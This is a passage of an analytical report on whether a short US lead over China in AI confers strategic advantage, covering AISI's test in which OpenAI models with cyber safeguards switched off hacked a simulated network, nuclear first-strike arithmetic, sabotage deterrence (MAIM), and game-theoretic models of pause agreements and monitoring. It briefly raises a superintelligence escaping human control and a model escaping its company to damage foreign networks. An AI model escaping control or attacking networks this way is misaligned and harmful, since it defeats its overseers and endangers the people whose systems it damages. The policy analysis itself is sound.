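The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, succeeded in every run on this network, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released four months earlier in July, never succeeded.

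The result has several limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test represents what OpenAI, a government or a thief could do with them, not what an ordinary customer could. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The report covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't measure how far OpenAI leads anyone else.

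Breaking into a network is also not enough to win a war. An attacker has to find the right network, stay hidden, and do damage when it will affect the fighting. The target can disconnect or rebuild the system, and an attack often reveals the flaw it exploited.

Most attackers so far haven't needed a frontier model. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but attacks had not risen comparably. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness.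 Because these attacks depend on how widely AI has spread, a lead of a few months would not protect a country from them. A lead matters more against well-defended targets that cheap models can't yet break into.

Slow adoption by defenders helps cyber attackers. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. A power company must make sure an automatic repair won't cut off its customers, while a hostile state can try its new model at once. Even if both sides get the same model on the same day, the attacker may start using it first.

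A brief lead could also have lasting effects. Suppose a state uses a six-month lead to hide access tools in 100 foreign networks, and defenders then find and remove 10 percent of the remaining tools each month. A year later, about 28 networks would still be compromised, although the lead in models might have ended long before.

### Weapons that need factories

Anthropic's *2028* paper claims that whichever government controls a new model could use its military abilities, such as choosing targets and coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that people have exaggerated how well AI works in drones, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces. Electricity's main effects were in communication, transport and logistics, where they attracted less attention than new weapons would have.

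Anthropic's claim is most plausible for weapons that already exist. If an army has 100,000 drones that accept software updates, a better model could improve all of them quickly. An army with 1,000 drones would gain far less from the same update, so the value of a lead in models depends on what a country has already manufactured.

For new weapons, differences in production speed can easily outweigh a lead of months. Suppose the leader's model designs a better drone six months before the follower's does. If the leader needs 18 months to reach full production and the follower needs ten, the follower reaches it two months before the leader. If the follower steals the design immediately, it reaches full production eight months before the leader.

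This is a concern for the United States because JPMorganChase describes the country as favouring software and highly sophisticated systems, and China as favouring practical, manufactured ones. The AI boom may also compete with industry for money. Furman finds that American spending on building factories fell by 22 percent over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates from the data-centre boom may have contributed, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

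### Whether AI could threaten nuclear forces

A state can't dominate a nuclear-armed rival that can still retaliate. Rendall and colleagues summarise the main worries, which are that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or help build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese, Russian and American nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers can't easily disrupt them.

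A successful first strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

If the attacker destroyed 95 percent of the weapons and had a missile defence that stopped 90 percent of the rest, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one got through. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike, and would have to trust a model's estimate of the chance of success.

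The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each weapon's failure is independent of the others. If all 200 weapons relied on the same command system, a single successful attack on it could stop many of them from being fired. A short lead in AI is more dangerous for command systems than for the search for submarines, because attacking a command system may need only software, while watching the oceans needs sensors that take years to build. Weapons that crews can launch without a central network reduce this danger but make an unauthorised launch more likely.

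Rendall and colleagues warn against being confident that superintelligence could or could not disarm a nuclear power. They compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also note that advanced AI may make some nuclear forces easier to protect. A lead of six to nine months in today's models doesn't seem close to enough for a disarming strike, but states that mistakenly fear such a strike could still act sooner in a crisis.

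### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted about 49 months, more than five times as long as the present American lead in AI.

The American nuclear monopoly did not allow the United States to dominate the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and in June 1948 blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in supplies. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, and a large crew needed about two days to assemble each one. The Soviet army could have threatened Western Europe even after an atomic attack. American leaders also had moral and political reasons not to start another war so soon after World War II. Meanwhile, spies gave Soviet scientists details of the American design, which the scientists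 followed closely in their first bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is good evidence that a capability doesn't by itself give a country control over its rival, even over several years. The country also needs enough of the weapon, a way to deliver it and the will to use it, and its rival keeps working on its own weapon in the meantime. The monopoly may still have helped to discourage a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although nobody can know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

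The comparison also has limits. The United States never tried to use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, so the episode doesn't show that an attempt would have failed. Atomic bombs also couldn't build more bombs or do research, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model onto every suitable chip it has and use the copies to improve the next model. A six-month lead would equal 49 months of progress at the old pace if research ran about eight times as fast, though METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times.

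### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is misleading because AI competition has no finish line. The United States won the race to the Moon by landing there, but military AI capabilities keep accumulating. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think supporters of racing should say openly if they want this.

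Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader speeds up its followers even when it keeps its methods secret. The release of OpenAI's o1 showed competitors that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek soon had one too. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Some technologies have stayed with their leaders for decades, including stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines. Arbel and Tokson attribute these exceptions to the factories, capital and practical know-how that such products need. By that reasoning, a lasting lead in AI is more likely to come from chips and power plants than from any one model.

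The strongest argument that a lead of months matters is that fast automated research could make the leader so much more capable within a few months that its rival has no useful response. Arbel and Tokson answer that diminishing returns, hardware and electricity will limit progress, and that a competitor will soon catch up once its own systems start improving themselves.

The last part of their answer is true only after the leader slows down. In the growth example above, the follower grows at the same accelerating pace as the leader, six months later, and still falls further behind until the leader reaches its limit. If the leader stops at 16 times its original output, its output is at least three times the follower's for about four and a half months. In that time it would have to notice its advantage, decide to use it and do something that the follower couldn't later undo.

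At today's speeds, four and a half months would be long enough for a large cyber campaign but much too short to build a missile defence. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, it might be long enough for both. A lead of that length could therefore be decisive, but only if AI speeds up construction as well as research, or if software alone can disable a rival's forces.

So far, there is more evidence that AI speeds up research than that it speeds up anything else. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that even research will keep accelerating, because models do far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

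A country would also have to control the system that gave it the advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself become the dominant power, and the country that built it would then lose along with its rivals.

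## Preventive action, deterrence and agreements between states

A state that believes a rival is about to gain a permanent lead may act before that happens, even if the belief is wrong. It could attack the rival, sabotage its AI projects or offer a deal. Which option looks best depends on how fast the balance of power is shifting and on whether each side can verify that the other is keeping its promises.

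### Why a declining state may act first

The political scientist James Fearon explained one cause of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things, so two states can always find some peaceful division that both would prefer to a war. But a state that is growing stronger can't commit to keeping that division once it is able to demand more. Its declining rival may therefore fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. It can cause a war even if both sides know each other's strength exactly.

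Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let B be the value of everything the two states are dividing. By fighting today, the rising state could secure M_R and the declining state M_D. By fighting one period later, the rising state could secure M_R′. Both states discount payoffs that come a period later by a factor δ, slightly below 1. No peaceful division can satisfy both if

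δM_R′ − M_R > B − (M_R + M_D).

The left side is what the rising state gains by waiting. The right side is what the two save by not fighting today.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that two states dispute a stake worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from war, so peace saves 20 in total. If the rising state's chance of winning will soon be 65 percent, it can expect 55 by waiting. The declining state wants at least 40, and the two claims total 95, so a deal is possible. If the chance will soon be 75 percent, the rising state can expect 65 by waiting. The claims then total 105, which exceeds the stake, and the declining state is better off fighting now.

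A "period" here is the time between chances to renegotiate. States have many chances to adjust to a 25-point shift spread over ten years, but they may have none if the same shift happens within six months.

The losses from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed the whole stake, in which case no shift in power would satisfy Powell's condition. Sabotage is much less destructive. If the two sides would lose only five points combined from sabotage and the retaliation for it, a six-point shift in power could make sabotage tempting, provided that it stopped the shift. A country worried about a rival's AI is therefore more likely to attack the rival's data centres or networks than to deliberately start a war.

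### Whether a short lead calms rivals or alarms them

If progress is steady, a short lead should ease tensions. A follower six months behind can expect to have today's best model in six months, so it risks little by waiting. It may also hope to overtake the leader, which a follower five years behind cannot.

A short lead becomes alarming if growth accelerates. In the earlier example, two accelerating economies are six months apart. If each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined output, the leader's chance rises from 57 to 67 percent between months 6 and 18, then by another 17 points in the next four and a half months. By Powell's reasoning, the danger is greatest late in the process, when the follower has the least time to bargain.

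A close race can also make each side think it is the one in decline. China may fear that the United States will automate research first and pull away. The United States may fear more surprises like Kimi K3. Published estimates of the American lead differ so widely that an official who wants to raise the alarm can find one to cite.

The calming effect seems stronger for now, because models still improve slowly enough for followers to respond. That could change well before anyone reaches superintelligence, because it only requires a follower to believe that the leader's next few months will be decisive.

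### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of preventive action could itself keep the peace. In their view, a state that built superintelligence and controlled it might dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of it might ruin everyone else. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none is likely to try to race ahead.

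Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that could give it dominance. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on which responses to expect, build large data centres away from cities and become more open about their projects.

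Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an imperfect parallel to nuclear deterrence, in which states threaten to retaliate if attacked and the threat has worked if nobody fires. Under MAIM, states threaten a rival for developing AI, so they have to judge when research that every power is already doing has become a bid for dominance.

That judgement requires seeing what the other side is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than MAIM assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what runs inside it, and even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. False alarms could also be common. Suppose a real bid for dominance happens in 5 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of these bids but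 raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Only 32 percent of their alarms would then be real.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work with imperfect information. This is plausible, since a state that might be caught already has a reason to hesitate. American companies are probably also easy for a state to spy on, because most are far from having the security to stop it. A company that reached SL5 would protect its lead from theft, but it would also make a rival less sure that it wasn't sprinting, a drawback that supporters of better security rarely mention.

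It is also unclear where states should draw the line. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but such AI could develop gradually. METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that, if the threshold had been a doubling of research speed, both governments would have been left arguing about whether the company had crossed it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), favours an earlier line because self-improving AI could leave rivals too little time to react. An earlier line is safer but covers more ordinary commercial work, so states would have to threaten sabotage over things companies do every month.

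Sabotage could also lead to a wider conflict, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state whose data centre burned down might not know who was responsible or whether more attacks were coming, and it could mistake an accident for an attack. Covert cyberattacks would be less provocative, but their deniability would make them less useful for deterrence, because a threat works best when the target knows who made it and what would trigger it.

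GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardest simulated network, which was undefended, suggests that cyber sabotage has become more feasible. But the leader also has the best models for defence, and a follower several months behind may be unable to break into a network guarded by those models.

The hardest requirement is speed, because the leader could cross the second half of the capability scale in three months. Sabotage only delays a project, and the delay has to be long. In Gan's main scenario, the follower would have to stop the leader's research for 12 months to catch up. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI company might recover faster because it can restart from a saved copy of its model on other chips. *Against racing to AGI* also points out that technical progress can make deterrence temporary.

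A short lead helps MAIM in one respect, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would need to delay the leader by only 4.4 months. But although a government considering a secret sprint should expect sabotage, no government can rely on sabotage to stop a rival in time.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

States could also hold back because they fear the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models when this fear would be strong enough to make them do so. In the model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of experts, and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

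The advantage of being in front enters the model in two ways. W is the *winner's advantage*, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. The capability lead, Δ, affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 on the same scale as Δ.

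Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

C ≥ 6.67 × W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

A state whose rival races does best to pause anyway if

C ≥ 5.67 × W × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Each number is the lowest cost of catastrophe at which that state pauses.

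| Capability lead | Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always pauses | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". If the states are level and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, both race (*Preemption*). If the harm is 3, level states both pause if each expects the other to, and both race otherwise (*Trust*). If the harm is still 3 but one state leads by 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it (*Subversion*). With the same lead and a harm of 5, both pause (*Safe Harmony*).

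A short lead lowers the cost at which a laggard will join a pause, from 3.6 to 1.6 in the table, because the laggard has less to gain by racing. But it also makes the frontrunner less willing to hold back alone. Near-equal rivals can end up either racing or pausing over a wide range of costs, so they have the most to gain from talking to each other.

Lower stakes help everyone. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states will join a mutual pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, has about the same effect, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

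Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, citing experts' open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this is about the views of researchers and the public from 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence of how Donald Trump or Xi Jinping weighs the risk. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence.

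In the model, even if both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as in a mutual race. "Pausing" is thus closer to building superintelligence carefully than to banning it. The model also leaves out time, so it can't represent a state that promises to pause, then cheats and gets caught.

### The price of an agreement

Gan's agreement game adds promises, cheating and inspections. In Gan's takeoff model, a longer mutual pause greatly reduces the global risk of catastrophe, as long as the first country to finish ends the danger from both. A 12-month pause lowers the risk from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause, which is too long for a leader to attempt alone, lowers it to 7 percent. If the follower stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the risk is still 79 percent even with a 24-month pause.

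The game uses the assumed payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses while the rival advances.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspections would expose a secret programme. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays 27m in advance and decides in secret whether to comply. If one cheats and the other finds out within the response window, w, the honest country restarts and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the honest country would get only 0.6 if it continued to wait. If the discovery comes too late, the cheater gets 3.2.

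Inspectors find a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 − 1.0). Neither will spend more than that on monitoring, so m also has an upper limit of 1.5/27, or about 0.056. This limit equals the minimum m needed to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by choosing an agreement over a race.

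At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so there are 12 months in which to detect cheating. Deterrence then requires only 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of detecting a cheater in time. That chance is enough because a cheater loses so much if caught.

It may not be enough for a real government, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5 on monitoring, the most either would pay, a secret programme would have a 51 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring. If a government doubts that its rival is as calculating as the model assumes, it would want monitoring to be much cheaper before it signed.

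### Why the agreement runs out

Compute keeps growing during a pause because companies still build data centres to serve customers. In Gan's model, this growth doubles the speed of research every year. Neither country's AI systems improve during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster.

Birch, the follower in the earlier examples, at first needs 12 months to catch up with a halted Aster. A year into a mutual pause, Birch's own research would run at 0.6 points a month instead of 0.3, and the catch-up formula gives 8.2 months. After two years, it would run at 1.2 points a month, and Birch would need 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which compute also grows during the catch-up, gives similar results.

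| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost needed to deter cheating | Does the agreement still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes the limit of 1.5 in month 18.9. Gan notes that this differs from Powell's theory, in which states can see power shifting. Here the visible gap doesn't change, so an analyst who watched only the two countries' best models would think the agreement was as safe as on the first day.

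The date is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |

Month 31.8 is also when Gan's example ends. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The approach in the last row works because shared safety research makes the agreement more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspections.

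The agreement's end date also depends on the value each country puts on full control of the technology, which Gan sets at 4. Raising it to 6 for both countries lengthens the shortest workable window to 8.6 months, and the agreement ends after about 12 months.

Gan also tries the much higher risks from the takeoff model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first, the honest country would rather wait than restart such a race, so its threat to do so isn't credible, and cheating is advantageous. The agreement can begin only in month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and it ends in month 10.4. Greater danger makes an agreement more valuable but can also make it harder to enforce.

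Another assumption is that a follower wins by overtaking the leader's frozen model, even though a follower that cheats throughout the pause still ends the takeoff period in second place. The agreement is easier to keep if a temporary lead is worth little, and harder if a country could use one for a large cyber campaign, for example.

### Agreements between equals

A follower that depends less on the leader catches up sooner, so the agreement is shorter. All four rows assume a six-month lead.

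| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |

China's share of the world's chips suggested that it would take about eight months to catch up. Interpolating between Gan's cases suggests that an agreement with such a follower would hold for only about four months at the assumed cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with equal compute could join an agreement, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

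If the two countries also have equally good models, cheating immediately puts one of them ahead, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Whether an agreement is possible then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement is never possible at the assumed cost. If a country needs 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it needs the whole 18-month takeoff period, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

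Equally powerful parties can have unequal stakes. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains more by cheating, and the agreement in the main example ends in month 10.8. A leader could extend the agreement by offering the follower a larger share of the benefits, but it might struggle to make that promise credible.

### The five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*

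The AI Futures Project describes a much longer agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without government action. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny.

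Gan proposes testing this plan against the shrinking window. Five years is a severe test because compute that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold in that time. By Gan's equations, a follower that needed 12 months to catch up at the start would need about one month by the end. To pass, the plan would need monitoring that costs less than a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the honest country would have to restart immediately.

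Open research probably also makes the two countries nearly equal in capability, so the better comparison assumes they are equals. Suppose a cheater needs as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first year of takeoff. After five years of compute growth, the cheater could make that progress in about 16 days.

The 16-day window assumes that the cheater can use all its compute in secret, which Plan A's inspections are meant to prevent. If it could hide only 1 percent, its research would run at a tenth of the speed and the window would be 4.7 months. That is long enough at half the assumed monitoring cost, but not at the full cost. Counting chips therefore helps a long pause much more than watching each model more closely. The counts have to be very accurate, because 1 percent of the chips in 2040 would be about ten times the country's entire stock when the pause began.

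Limiting the growth of compute would directly address the cause of the shrinking window. If neither country added chips during the pause, the window would not shrink. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a version of the plan that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, so the model can't be used to predict whether either country would accept such a limit.

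Other readers criticized the plan from the opposite side. One argued that researchers will probably find a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that counting chips would not help then. This reader wanted to restrict publication to vetted researchers and to place Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another answered that both governments would then know the method and could each run it secretly. The plan's defenders replied that it already includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90 percent of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. The disagreement matters a great deal because if a method needed only a thousandth of the compute, hiding 1 percent of it would leave a government with more than enough to run the method.

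Gan's monitoring cost does not include the security risk that inspections create for the inspected country. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work on arms control Gan cites, argue that agreements are rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger the country that allows it. For example, inspectors who find out where the chips are would also know where to aim the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

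### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far signed no agreement that limits AI development. Their current talks began shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

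At the end of the visit, the US and China announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline, but that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

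Trump's own position is less clear. A week after the summit, The Star reported that he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a ChinaTechNews report on a speech by Bessent (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

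In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

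Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship. It doesn't mention whether the round of AI talks due in November took place. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails, and that Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the meeting. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but that neither side has explained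 how that would work.

These agreements contain no pause, inspections or chip counts, so in terms of Gan's game, neither country has given up anything that would need monitoring. The agreements may still reduce the danger of misread accidents. If a model escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese networks, a quick and believable explanation could prevent Beijing from treating it as an attack. The value of such a warning depends on details the governments haven't published, such as whether a company has to tell its own government soon enough for the warning to be useful.

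An exchange of testing methods could eventually become the shared safety research that makes Gan's agreement last longer, but only if each side could check that the other was doing it. Chip controls are a harder subject because they slow the follower, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but are also one of China's main grievances. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over the controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. A shared list of reportable incidents would be an easier goal for that meeting than any limit on AI, since neither side would have to give up any of its lead.
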